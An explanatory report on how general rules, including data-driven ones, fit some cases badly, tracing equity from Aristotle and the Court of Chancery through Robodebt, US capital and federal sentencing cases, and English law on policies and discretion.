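# How AI systems can do justice to cases their general rules fit badly

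## General rules and the cases they fit badly

A general rule sets one outcome for every case that has certain features. A landlord who accepts only tenants without pets applies such a rule, and so does a judge who must impose at least ten years for a particular crime. Banks, employers, welfare offices and courts make many decisions this way. Computers now apply many of these rules, including some that a program, not a person, derived from records of past cases.

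Every general rule has exceptions, cases in which it gives a wrong or unjust result. Lawyers call correcting these results "equity", which Aristotle defined as the correction of law where it falls short because of its generality. (This sense of the word has nothing to do with equality between groups.) Machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data, has run into the same problem more recently, with models that are accurate overall but wrong about particular people.

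### Why institutions use rules anyway

A landlord who bans pets cares about damage to the flat but cannot know beforehand who will cause it. The ban therefore relies on the generalisation that tenants with pets do more damage than tenants without. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) mentions this as a generalisation that the law allows landlords to act on. The ban uses pet ownership, which is easy to check, as a proxy for damage, and the two do not quite match. It turns away the owner of an elderly, placid cat that would have harmed nothing, so it is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover. It is also under-inclusive, since it lets in the tenant who has no pets and wrecks the kitchen.

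Careful drafting can reduce the number of cases a rule fits badly, but cannot eliminate them. The landlord could allow cats over ten years old and turn away people with a history of noise complaints. The landlord would then have more to check, and applicants who matched on every item would still get the same answer. Binns (2020) makes this point about statistical models in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*. Some researchers design models to give similar people similar results, which they call individual fairness, but such a model still generalises between people who share the same features. It therefore falls short of individualised justice, the ideal that a person be judged on their own circumstances and not only by a rule drawn from similar cases.

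The landlord could also drop the rule and interview everybody. Institutions that handle thousands of cases seldom do this, partly because of the cost, but also for better reasons. A published rule lets people know where they stand before they apply, sign or act. It also helps to secure equal treatment. Binns notes a long tradition, going back to Aristotle, that like cases should be treated alike, so two judges with identical cases should reach the same answer. American legislatures adopted mandatory minimum sentences for both reasons, intending to make punishment fairer, more consistent and more predictable.

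Rules also restrain the people who apply them. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer discussed this in *Formalism* (1988). Formalism is the practice of deciding by the terms of a rule, with little or no weight given to its purpose or to the justice of the result, and lawyers mostly use the word as an insult. Schauer found that the idea behind its various uses is that rules narrow a decision-maker's choice, and he argued that sometimes they can and should. An official who may set a rule aside whenever the outcome looks wrong is judging case by case and treating the rule as advice, which exposes the public to that official's mistakes and prejudices. A rule therefore keeps its advantages only if it holds in at least some cases where it gives a poor result, and anyone who wants to allow exceptions has to take this into account.

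### Rules that a model learns

A learned rule is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a model acquires from data and then applies to new people. A bank, for example, has records of many old loans, with details such as each borrower's income, occupation and address, and a note of whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores, which estimate the chance of repayment, match those outcomes as closely as possible on average. The model then scores each new applicant, and the bank lends to those above some cut-off. In practice the bank judges each applicant by what happened with earlier borrowers whose forms looked similar.

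A learned rule is over- and under-inclusive, just as the landlord's is, but its exceptions are harder to foresee because nobody drafted it. Anyone who reads a ban on pets can think of the placid cat. Cen and Raghavan argue that it is usually impossible to say in advance who a learned rule's exceptions are, because a bank that knew would correct those people's scores and would hardly need the model. Adding one record to the training data, or slightly changing the measure of success, can also produce a different rule that misjudges different people, so an applicant may get a loan under one model and not under another.

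### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what a badly fitting rule can do at scale. It ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare benefits that the government believed it had overpaid. It is a useful first case because officials wrote its central rule by hand, rather than having a model learn it from data, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

Australian law ties these benefits to what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only the income that employers reported, often as a single figure for the whole year. The Robodebt system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period and compared the result with the income the person had declared. If the two differed and the person did not give an acceptable explanation, the system calculated a debt from the averaged figure.

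Suppose someone earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and lives on benefits for the other 13, truthfully declaring no income. The year's earnings of $26,000 average $1,000 a fortnight, and the system assumes that income even in the fortnights when the person earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. (These rates are invented to keep the sums simple.) With no income, the person is entitled to the full $500, which is what the government paid. With an assumed income of $1,000, the benefit falls by half of $900, to $50. The system therefore treats $450 of each payment as a mistake and bills the person for 13 × $450 = $5,850. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty could add another $585. The annual total and the average are both correct, but the person owes nothing because they had no income in the fortnights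 when they received benefits.

Deanna Amato, whose 2019 court case led the government to concede that the method was unlawful, had a similar history. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student payment only for the second half.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who analysed the department's records for the public inquiry into the scheme, reported in an article on Austaxpolicy that few recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. The share was under 3 per cent for those on youth payments, around 5 per cent for those on the main unemployment and student payments, and between 5 and 10 per cent for parents. More than 80 per cent of those with variable incomes had periods when they were over $200 a fortnight away from their own average. Robodebt's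 rule therefore fitted badly for nearly every recipient who had a job. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement with the victims, Murphy (2021) thought the flaw should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge, since so many people on benefits do casual or intermittent work.

The government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, under Catherine Holmes. The overview of the commission's *Report* (2023), reprinted in Tasmanian Times, explains how the scheme grew so large. Before Robodebt, staff looked each year at about 20,000 of the files with the biggest discrepancies. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for detailed pay records. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little staff time as possible. People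 could in principle correct the figures, but they now had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, overturned some people's debts because averaging alone could not prove what they had earned. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging in others. Relief given one person at a time helps those who know how to ask for it but leaves a bad rule in place for everyone else. When a rule misjudges most of the people it covers, replacing it is more important than granting exceptions.

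The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission made 57 recommendations, including that any automated decision-making in government should come with a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation and published business rules.

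In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, on top of about $112 million in 2021, and put the number of people wrongly pursued at about 433,000. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) gives Robodebt's total cost to the government as more than $2.4 billion.

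Australia still uses hand-written rules of this general type, including one that sorts older people into funding levels for aged care. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that rule's administration unreasonable because assessors cannot change a result they judge clinically wrong, as EconoTimes reported in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

### Three kinds of misfit

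Rules can fail people by predicting wrongly, defeating their own purpose or being unduly harsh, and a remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for another. This three-way division is this report's own and not a standard one in law or computer science.

A rule makes a wrong prediction when it gets a fact about a person wrong. For example, a bank's model might give a low score to an applicant who would have repaid the loan. "Prediction" here also includes estimates of past facts, such as Robodebt's guess at what someone earned in a given fortnight.

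A defeated purpose is a misfit in which applying a rule correctly works against the aim it was made for. The standard example comes from a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications, which here includes ordinary cars, and a penumbra of doubtful ones. Fuller replied with the example of a military truck from the Second World War, set on a pedestal as a memorial. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller's point was that the wording of a rule can never settle a case by itself. Later writers added other vehicles, including an ambulance, as *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) recounts. The ambulance is the plainest case of a defeated purpose. If the ban exists to keep visitors safe, stopping an ambulance on its way to an injured visitor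 does the opposite, even though an ambulance is clearly a vehicle.

A rule can also be unduly harsh, when it serves its aim but treats someone more severely than justice allows. Cen and Raghavan cite *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences. A court may be right that the defendant committed the crime, and a fixed penalty may well make sentencing more consistent, as intended. The justices nevertheless required courts to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence before imposing a punishment so grave and irrevocable.

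Better prediction can fix only wrong predictions, and not always those. A camera that recognises vehicles without error will still turn the ambulance away every time. A model could be trained to predict what the park authority would want done about the memorial truck, or how hard a penalty would fall on a particular family. Before those predictions can settle a case, someone must decide whether the authority's aim may override the words of its rule, and how much hardship is too much. Records of past cases show how other people answered those questions, but not whether they answered well.

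A single scheme can fit cases badly in more than one way. Robodebt's main fault was factual, and accurate fortnightly pay records would have removed the false debts. But those records would not have helped people who really had been overpaid. They faced sudden demands for money they had spent years before, and could not find out how the department had calculated the sum. Holmes considered the process unreasonable for them too, and questioned how many of their debts were large enough to justify disrupting their lives.

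## Equity from Aristotle to the Court of Chancery

Plato argued in the *Statesman* that a wise king would rule better than any set of laws, because no law suits everyone it covers. His pupil Aristotle proposed keeping the laws and having judges correct them where they fit badly. English lawyers later used his few paragraphs on the subject to justify the Court of Chancery, which for several centuries gave people relief from the ordinary law.

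### Aristotle's argument

Aristotle's word for equity is *epieikeia*, which some translators render as "decency". In everyday Greek it was also a general term of praise, and this creates a puzzle, sometimes called the paradox of equity. Aristotle begins with it in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. People praise both what is just and what is equitable. If the two are different, it seems that one of them cannot be good. If both are good, they seem to be the same, yet an equitable decision often departs from what the law lays down.

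Aristotle held that equity is a kind of justice, better than legal justice but not better than justice as such. His argument starts from the fact that laws are general, while on some matters no general statement is right in every case. Shiner (1994), in *Aristotle's Theory of Equity*, gives the example of someone who takes a neighbour's garden hose without permission to fight a fire at home. Taking other people's things is usually wrong, but not in this case. A lawgiver who has to legislate on such a matter therefore writes down what is right in most cases, knowing that it will be wrong in some.

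In the chapter that one English translation heads *Of equity*, Aristotle says that when a general law fits a case badly, the defect lies in the nature of human action, not in the law or the lawgiver. Shiner connects this with Aristotle's wider theory of knowledge, in which the abstract sciences can reach truths that have no exceptions, but practical affairs vary too much for that.

So when the law's general words handle a case badly, the judge should decide as the lawgiver would have done if present, and as he would have written into the law had he known of the case. These two tests can give different results. A lawgiver present in court could let the hose-taker off, but one amending the law would have to describe an exception that other people with burning houses could also use.

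Aristotle adds that some matters vary so much that no law can cover them, so a city must settle them by decree, a decision made for one occasion. He compares such a decree to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the outline of an uneven stone. Zahnd (1996), in *The Application of Universal Laws to Particular Cases*, argues that this ruler is still a standard because it works like a modern tape measure, which bends around an object and still measures it in the same units.

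Aristotle gives an example in the *Rhetoric*. Lawmakers want to punish people who wound others with weapons, but a lifetime would be too short to list every kind and size of weapon, so they write the law broadly. In Zahnd's version, the law forbids wounding with an iron instrument. A man who hits someone while wearing a ring is guilty under the written words, although Aristotle considers him innocent of that offence.

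The *Rhetoric* also recommends leniency. Aristotle distinguishes crimes from errors of judgement and from misfortunes, which are harmful acts whose results nobody could have expected. He tells readers to be merciful to human weakness, to give more weight to what the lawgiver meant than to what he said, and to consider a person's intentions, the whole story, and what the person has usually been like.

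This advice covers two kinds of misfit. In the first, applying the law defeats its purpose, as convicting the ring-wearer would if the law was aimed at dangerous weapons. In the second, the law is unduly harsh even though it may be serving its purpose. If a decent man gives way to anger and stabs someone, the lawgiver may have wanted to punish exactly that, so asking what the lawgiver would have said may not justify mercy for him.

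Aristotle did not want judges to make exceptions freely. In a passage that John Tasioulas cites in *The Paradox of Equity* (1996), Aristotle recommends that well-drawn laws settle as many points as possible and leave few to the judges. Legislators have more time to think and are less exposed to clever pleading, and a city can more easily find a few people who can write good laws than the many it would need to decide every case on its merits.

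### Whether equity departs from the law

Modern readers disagree about how much power this gives a judge. Gardner (2000), in *The Virtue of Justice and the Character of Law*, took Aristotle to mean that judges may depart from the law for the sake of justice, and called equity "justice's rebellion against law". Some just decisions, such as King Solomon's, cannot be turned into a sound rule, but a legal system pushes judges to make each decision a rule for later cases. Sometimes they have to resist that pressure.

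Beever (2004) objected that this reading conflicts with other passages in Aristotle, in *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice*. Aristotle contrasts a judge, who goes by the law, with an arbitrator, who goes by the equity of the case, and this contrast disappears if judges may also put the law aside whenever it is unjust. Aristotle also describes the equitable person as someone who takes less than their share even with the law on their side, but the law would not be on their side if courts always corrected unjust claims. Finally, Aristotle warns legislators against changing laws for small gains, and Beever found it strange that judges should be free of the same caution.

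On Beever's own reading, equity in court is a way of interpreting legislation. The judge carries out what the lawmakers intended where their general words failed to express it, and has no authority to apply a better idea of justice than theirs. If an oligarchy passes a law obliging the poor to serve the rich, a judge there must enforce it, though an equitable rich man will not insist on being served.

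Beever finds the same division of labour in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman on a quiet road. The House of Lords held that the club was not negligent, because the chance of such an accident was small. The club had already paid her damages after losing in the court below, and it never asked for the money back. The judges may have been right about the law, and the club acted equitably by not insisting on repayment.

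Beever's reading fits Aristotle's test better, since that test refers to the lawgiver, not the judge's own conscience. It also narrows equity's scope, because although both readings help the ring-wearer, only Gardner's lets a court help someone on whom the legislature deliberately placed an unjust burden. *Natural Justice and Loyalty to the Legislator in Aristotle’s Theory of Equity* takes a middle position. It argues that the legislator worked from basic principles of natural justice, so a judge who follows the legislator's intention applies those principles too. This argument does not cover the oligarchs, who were not trying to be just.

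Writers also disagree about whether equity will always be necessary. Zahnd reports that most take Aristotle's equity to fill gaps in the law, which implies that its role should shrink as legislatures pass more laws. Shiner rejects the idea of a gap, because Aristotle's verb means "to fall short", as an arrow might, and the law on assault does cover the ring-wearer, though wrongly. More legislation can deal with unregulated subjects, but it too will fall short. Shiner's view is more convincing because Aristotle claims that the trouble lies in the subject matter.

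Equity also tends towards leniency, as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum observed. Tasioulas agreed but thought that she had overlooked part of the reason, which is that equity operates alongside the principle that courts may punish only what was already a crime. A judge can therefore spare someone whom the words of a criminal law cover but should not convict someone whom they miss. Scotland's High Court had a power to declare seriously wrongful conduct criminal after the event, which it last openly used in 1838. Critics condemn that power because it violates this principle. Civil disputes, which made up most of Chancery's work, lack this bias towards leniency because leniency towards one party usually disadvantages the other.

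### How the Court of Chancery worked

The Lord Chancellor was the medieval king's chief administrator, and usually a bishop. A textbook that Shiner quotes traces the Court of Chancery's origin to the king's leftover power to do justice where the ordinary courts could not. Those courts applied the common law, which royal judges had built up through their decisions. To sue in them, a person needed a writ, a royal order in a set form, and each form suited one type of claim. People whose complaint matched no form took it to the king or his Chancellor. So did people who said they were too poor to sue, or that their opponent was powerful enough to frighten a local jury. Many petitioned over land that someone else held on trust for them, because the common-law courts recognised only the formal owner.

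A debtor who had paid but forgotten to take back the bond could also need the Chancellor's help. A bond was a sealed document acknowledging a debt, and common-law judges treated it as conclusive proof of the debt. A dishonest creditor who still had the bond could therefore collect twice. The debtor could not tell the jury that he had paid, because until 1851 the common-law courts generally did not let the parties to a case give evidence.

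In Chancery the debtor filed a written complaint called a bill. The Chancellor issued a subpoena, which ordered the creditor to appear on pain of a penalty. The creditor had to answer each allegation in writing and on oath, and the Chancellor could make him produce documents. The Chancellor then decided the case without a jury. The common-law rule had produced a wrong finding about a past fact, much as Robodebt's averaging did. Chancery could correct the error because it could question the creditor, the one person who certainly knew whether he had received the money.

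The court also dealt with cases that a rule fitted badly even when all the facts were known. A borrower of £100 might sign a bond promising to pay £200 if he missed the day for repayment. If he came with the money a day late, a common-law court would enforce the bond for £200. The threat of a penalty served its purpose of making borrowers pay on time. By the seventeenth century Chancery nevertheless regularly gave relief from undue harshness in such cases, limiting the lender to the £100 plus interest and costs, because the full penalty was out of proportion to the harm.

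Chancery made exceptions to the Statute of Frauds where applying it would have defeated its purpose. Parliament passed the statute in 1677 to stop people from inventing agreements and supporting them with perjured witnesses. It barred lawsuits over sales of land unless there was written evidence of the agreement. Dishonest sellers exploited this requirement by agreeing a sale by word of mouth, letting the buyer move in and improve the property, and then denying that any binding contract existed. From the 1680s the Chancellors enforced such agreements if the buyer had already acted on them, reasoning that the statute would otherwise become a means of committing fraud.

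Chancery did all this without changing the common law. Its orders bound a particular person, which is what lawyers still mean when they say that equity acts *in personam*. The creditor with the uncancelled bond still had a valid claim in the common-law courts, but the Chancellor could protect the debtor who had already paid by forbidding the creditor to pursue it and imprisoning him if he disobeyed. The rule that a sealed bond proves a debt remained in force for everyone else, so merchants could go on relying on bonds.

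The court helped only on certain conditions, which lawyers summarized in maxims. A petitioner had to come with "clean hands", meaning that he had behaved properly in the matter. He also had to treat the other side fairly, so the late borrower escaped the penalty only by paying what he actually owed. Someone who waited too long could lose the right to relief, and the Chancellor would usually not intervene if an award of money from a common-law court was enough. Another maxim, "equity follows the law", meant that the court started from the ordinary rule.

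These conditions kept exceptions rare and discouraged people from abusing them. They also made relief depend on the petitioner's conduct, however badly the rule fitted the case. A borrower who had cheated the lender in the same transaction might have to pay the whole penalty, though it was as excessive for him as for an honest borrower.

### The Earl of Oxford's case

An Act of 1571 allowed colleges to lease their land for up to 21 years, or for the lifetimes of three named people, and made any other transfer "utterly void". Its aim was to stop college heads from giving away property meant to support learning. Magdalene College, Cambridge, nevertheless sold some land at Aldgate, in London, to Queen Elizabeth I, who granted it to a Genoese merchant, Benedict Spinola. The people involved generally assumed that the Act did not cover a sale to the monarch. Edward de Vere, Earl of Oxford, bought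 the land in 1580 and built 130 houses on it.

More than twenty years later, a new master of the college, Barnabas Gooch, decided that the original sale was void and leased part of the land to John Smith. John Warren, whose lease came from the Earl's side, sued Smith in the common-law courts and lost. Chief Justice Edward Coke held that the Act applied to the Queen as well, because Parliament had passed it to protect learning and because the monarch, as the source of justice, could not be exempt. The college was therefore entitled to the land and the houses.

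The Earl's son Henry, who had inherited the estate, then petitioned Chancery with another tenant. Gooch and Smith refused to answer the bill, and the court sent them to the Fleet Prison for contempt. In 1615 the Chancellor, Lord Ellesmere, ordered that the Earl and his tenants keep the land undisturbed and forbade their opponents to enforce Coke's ruling.

Ellesmere gave a general reason much like Aristotle's, that people's actions are too varied for any general law to suit them all. He also cited the Bible's teaching that whoever builds a house ought to live in it. In *The Earl of Oxford's Case In Chancery* he explained that a Chancellor sets a judgment aside because of "the hard conscience of the party" who obtained it, even if the judgment contains no error. He did not say that Coke had misread the Act.

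He needed this argument because Aristotle's test might well have favoured the college. A Parliament that wanted to save colleges from their own bad bargains could have considered this one and declared it void. The Act's terms covered the case, and applying them served its aim. The outcome was unjust because the college would gain 130 houses for which it had paid nothing, at the expense of people who had bought and built in good faith. The exception also harmed Magdalene, one of the institutions the Act protected. The college later put up a gargoyle of Spinola, who it believed had cheated it out of the land.

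Coke's judges had upheld one party's title, and Chancellor Ellesmere was threatening that party with prison. King James I referred the conflict between the courts to his law officers, including Francis Bacon. They sided with Ellesmere, and in 1616 the King ruled that equity should prevail where it conflicted with the common law.

### From conscience to precedent

The lawyer and scholar John Selden, a younger contemporary of Ellesmere, made a well-known complaint, quoted by Zahnd, that equity is unpredictable because it depends on the conscience of whoever is Chancellor. He said this was like making the Chancellor's foot the standard measure of length, and "what an uncertain measure this would be", since one Chancellor has a long foot and another a short one.

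Zahnd replies that equity, properly understood, lets the judge adapt a general standard to the facts of a case, not invent one. This is a fair defence of Aristotle, whose judge works from the lawgiver's purpose, but a less persuasive one of the early Chancery. Ellesmere's judgment that the college's claim was wicked did not come from the Act of 1571, and another Chancellor could have seen the college as recovering property that its officers had no right to sell.

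Chancellors responded by behaving more like other judges. During the seventeenth century they increasingly expected petitioners to cite an earlier case in which the court had given similar relief, and in the eighteenth century this became normal. In 1818 Lord Eldon said that nothing would pain him more on leaving office than to have justified the reproach that equity varied like the Chancellor's foot. By then equity had become a body of settled doctrine on trusts, mortgages, injunctions and other subjects, which lawyers could learn and clients could plan around.

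This change was partly a matter of fairness. Once one late borrower had escaped the penalty on his bond, the next could reasonably ask for the same treatment, and a Chancellor who refused would have to explain the difference. Such consistency also guards against favouritism. But each successful exception became a new general rule, and a petitioner whose hardship resembled no reported case was in much the same position as a medieval litigant whose complaint fitted no writ. The American jurist Roscoe Pound called this the "decadence of equity" in 1905, and Tasioulas notes that the historian Henry Maine had seen both Roman and English equity become rigid in the same way.

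Having separate courts also meant that someone whose claim involved both law and equity might have to bring two cases. Chancery had become so slow and expensive that Charles Dickens built *Bleak House* around a lawsuit whose costs use up the whole disputed estate. The Judicature Acts of 1873 and 1875 merged the courts into one system, in which any judge could apply both bodies of rules. The Acts kept King James's order of priority, so equity still prevails when the two conflict. English law preserved what the Chancellors had decided, but it no longer had a separate court dedicated to relieving people from the rest of the law.

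### Implicit exceptions

Legal philosophers returned to this subject in the twentieth century under the name "defeasibility", a term Hart introduced into legal theory. A rule is defeasible if a circumstance it does not mention can defeat it, so a complete statement of the rule would end with an "unless" followed by a list of exceptions that nobody could finish. Christopher St. Germain, an early defender of Chancery, had already written in the sixteenth century that every general rule of human law contains exceptions "secretly understood".

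Schauer rejected the view that a rule already contains its exceptions and a judge merely finds them. He pointed out that officials often apply a rule as written even when they see a good reason not to. He concluded that whether a rule is defeasible, or open to unstated exceptions, depends on how people in a legal system choose to treat it, so people have to argue for or against giving judges the power to make exceptions.

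Lewis, in *Grounding Equitable Powers*, argues for granting equitable powers openly. He imagines a law that fines bus passengers up to £100 for travelling without validating their tickets. A passenger boards a full bus with her frail father and finds him a seat before validating her ticket. An inspector stops her on her way to the machine and fines her £90. The legislature wanted to catch fare dodgers, but it also wanted a cheap system that deterred everyone, and inspectors cannot easily verify what a passenger was about to do. Her case may therefore fall within the law's purpose, and if it does, appealing to that purpose will not help her.

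Lewis thinks that judges in such cases make an exception, even when they say they have found one. He wants the law to authorise this and set the conditions, because a judge who uses an acknowledged power has to give reasons for using it. He distinguishes two forms of this power. A judge may interpret a statute in the light of its purpose, as Aristotle would on Beever's reading, or suspend it for the parties in one case because it conflicts with a higher norm, such as a constitutional right. Chile's Constitutional Court can authorise an ordinary judge to suspend a statute in this way, and the statute remains valid for everyone else. This resembles Chancery's orders against individuals, except that it is based on a constitution rather than the Chancellor's conscience.

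### Equity as a check on the rest of the law

Henry Smith, a property scholar at Harvard, offers a different explanation in *Equity as Meta-Law* (2021). He describes equity as second-order law, which governs how people may use other law. He argues that ordinary rules should be simple and general because most people deal with one another in good faith. But simple rules work badly when many people's interests are entangled or when valid rights collide. They are also open to opportunism, by which Smith means obeying the letter of the rules while exploiting them in ways their makers could not practically have blocked in advance.

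Drafting rules in more detail is a poor way to stop opportunists, since each new clause shows them where the next loophole is. Lord Hardwicke, an eighteenth-century Chancellor, refused to define fraud because he believed people would always devise new schemes to get around a definition. A second-order check can be vaguer because it applies to fewer people. Smith says courts apply the simple rule unless they see a warning sign, such as bad faith or a hardship far greater than the benefit to the other side. They then look more closely, and any order they make binds only the people involved and does not change the rule.

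Suppose a builder accidentally puts a wall a few centimetres over a boundary. The strip it occupies is worth £500, and moving the wall would cost £50,000. If the neighbour had an automatic right to have the wall removed, she could demand almost £50,000 for agreeing to leave it there. A court applying equitable principles can refuse to order demolition and award her a modest sum instead. It will be much less sympathetic to a builder who crossed the line on purpose, expecting to pay £500 for land that the neighbour did not want to sell. The boundary rule still applies to everyone else, and neither party can use it to exploit the other.

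Smith's theory explains a good deal of what Chancery did. The creditor who sued twice on one bond was an opportunist, as was the seller who hid behind the Statute of Frauds, and Ellesmere evidently thought Magdalene College was one too. The theory explains less of Aristotle, because nobody was exploiting the law when the ring-wearer struck his blow, or when an inspector applied the ticket rule honestly to a woman helping her father. Her £90 fine is also hardly the kind of gross hardship that would prompt a court to look more closely. She can get relief only if the inspector or the judge has authority to excuse people whom a rule fits badly, even when no one has behaved badly.

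## How modern law makes room for individual circumstances

Modern legislatures and courts have several ways of letting officials adjust for individual circumstances. A constitution may forbid automatic use of the most severe punishments, so courts must consider each offender individually. Sentencing guidelines set a normal punishment and let the judge depart from it. Officials who follow a policy may have to listen to people who think it should not apply to them. Some statutes contain a hardship clause, which lets an official soften a result the statute would otherwise require. Data-protection law also gives people the right to involve a human when a computer alone makes an important decision.

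### Penalties too grave for a fixed rule

The American cases on this subject began with *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as the states then used it, mainly because juries had no guidance and chose who would die almost arbitrarily. North Carolina responded by making death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder.

James Woodson received a death sentence under the new law. He had waited in a car as a lookout while two other men robbed a shop and one of them killed the cashier. He said one of the robbers had hit him and threatened to kill him if he did not come along, but once the jury found him guilty, nothing about him or his part in the crime could affect the sentence. The US Supreme Court overturned his sentence in *Woodson v. North Carolina*, calling consideration of the individual case "constitutionally indispensable" before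 a death sentence. The justices also doubted that North Carolina had removed discretion, because many jurors would still consider the penalty when deciding whether to convict, and the statute gave them no standards for doing so.

Ohio law once required judges to impose death for the worst murders unless one of three listed exceptions applied: the victim had helped to bring the offence about, the defendant had acted under duress or strong provocation, or the crime was mainly the product of mental illness or deficiency. Sandra Lockett, aged 21, had driven the getaway car for a robbery in which an accomplice shot a pawnbroker, and neither her age nor her minor role was on the list. The drafters had not foreseen a case like hers, which is the defect Aristotle found in laws generally. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the US Supreme Court overturned her death sentence. It held that in nearly all capital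 cases the sentencer must be free to consider anything about the defendant's character, record or offence that the defence offers as a reason for a lesser penalty.

*Furman* and *Lockett* are in tension, because a jury that may show mercy for any reason can also show it inconsistently. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1990 that nobody could reconcile the two requirements, and that he would stop enforcing the one in *Lockett*. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed in 1994 that they conflicted, but concluded that the death penalty itself was unconstitutional.

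The requirement of individual consideration protects very few offenders. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Court upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing 672 grams of cocaine, and declined to extend the requirement beyond the death penalty. It later made an exception for offenders under 18. Under *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), states may not make life without parole automatic when they commit murder. The judge must first consider factors such as the offender's immaturity, home life, part in the crime and prospects of reform.

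Considering a young offender's circumstances may not change the sentence. In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a judge can impose life without parole without finding that a young offender is beyond reform, or explaining the sentence in those terms, as long as the judge was free to choose a lesser sentence. Evan Miller, who was 14 when he and a friend killed a neighbour, won a new sentencing hearing in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012). An Alabama judge heard evidence about his childhood and in 2021 sentenced him to life without parole again.

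### Sentencing guidelines

For most other federal crimes, American law has tried to combine a rule with room to depart from it. Until the 1980s, a federal judge could usually choose any sentence up to a statutory maximum. In a 1974 study, researchers gave 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont the same 20 case files. For one extortionist, the judges' proposed sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. The man's circumstances could not explain the difference, since every judge had read the same file.

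Congress created a Sentencing Commission in 1984, and the Commission's guidelines took effect in 1987. They use a table with 43 levels of seriousness and six categories of criminal record. Robbery starts at level 20, and the judge adds or subtracts levels for details such as the use of a gun or a guilty plea. At level 20, an offender with little or no record faces 33 to 41 months, and one in the third category faces 41 to 51. Originally a judge could leave the range only for a circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered, and not simply because the judge found the punishment too harsh. This resembles Aristotle's test, with the Commission as lawgiver.

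*United States v. Booker* (2005) gave federal judges much of their power to depart from the sentencing guidelines. Freddie Booker's guideline maximum was just under 22 years, based on the facts the jury had found. The judge then found that he had possessed far more crack cocaine than the jury had found, which raised the guideline minimum to 30 years. The Supreme Court held that this violated his right to have a jury decide facts that increase the maximum sentence, and it made the guidelines advisory as a remedy. Judges must still calculate the range, but they then weigh it against the nature of the offence, the defendant's history and other factors in the statute. In 2007 the Court confirmed that judges may also depart from the range because they disagree with the Sentencing Commission's policy.

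After *Booker*, a defendant's sentence depended more on which judge heard the case. Crystal Yang, a law professor and economist, linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and reported in 2014 that differences between judges had doubled. Courts usually assign cases at random, so over time the judges in one courthouse see similar mixes of defendants, and closer attention to individual circumstances would not explain why one judge's average sentence is much longer than another's.

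The evidence on race is less clear. In a 2012 report, the Commission estimated that black men's sentences were 5.5 per cent longer than those of similar white men in 2003 and 2004, and 19.5 per cent longer between late 2007 and 2011. Yang (2015) estimated a much smaller increase in the gap after *Booker*, of almost two months, or about 4 per cent of the average sentence. Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi (2013) followed cases from arrest to sentence and found no increase at the time of the ruling. They objected that studies like the Commission's compare people whose charges already reflect prosecutors' choices, and so don't measure any unfairness in charging.

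Starr and Rehavi's point about prosecutors also shows a limit of *Booker*, which made the guidelines advisory but left mandatory minimums in place. These minimums bind the judge whatever the guidelines recommend. A prosecutor who chooses a charge with a ten-year minimum can therefore prevent most of the defendant's circumstances from lowering the sentence below ten years. The exceptions are narrow, mainly for people who help the prosecution and for some low-level drug offenders.

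### Policies and the duty to listen

Officials who award grants, licences or benefits often write their own policies to handle many applications consistently. English law permits this but forbids them to "fetter" their discretion, which means treating a policy as binding when Parliament gave them a choice.

In the leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a statute let the government give firms grants towards new equipment. Officials had a policy of paying nothing for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but each one cost about £20, so it got nothing. If the threshold was meant to avoid paperwork over trivial sums, it arguably did not serve that purpose here. The House of Lords nevertheless ruled against the company, whose arguments officials had heard and rejected. Lord Reid said that a department may adopt a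 policy precise enough to be called a rule, provided that it is willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say".

The applicant therefore has to supply the reason for an exception, and the official has to consider it seriously. Courts do not usually ask whether they would have reached the same decision, but they can object to a policy whose exceptions nobody could ever qualify for. In 2006 the Court of Appeal considered the policy of a Swindon health trust that paid for the breast cancer drug Herceptin only in exceptional cases. The trust had said that cost was not the issue, and it could not explain what would make one eligible patient more exceptional than another. The court held the policy irrational and ruled for the patient, Ann Marie Rogers.

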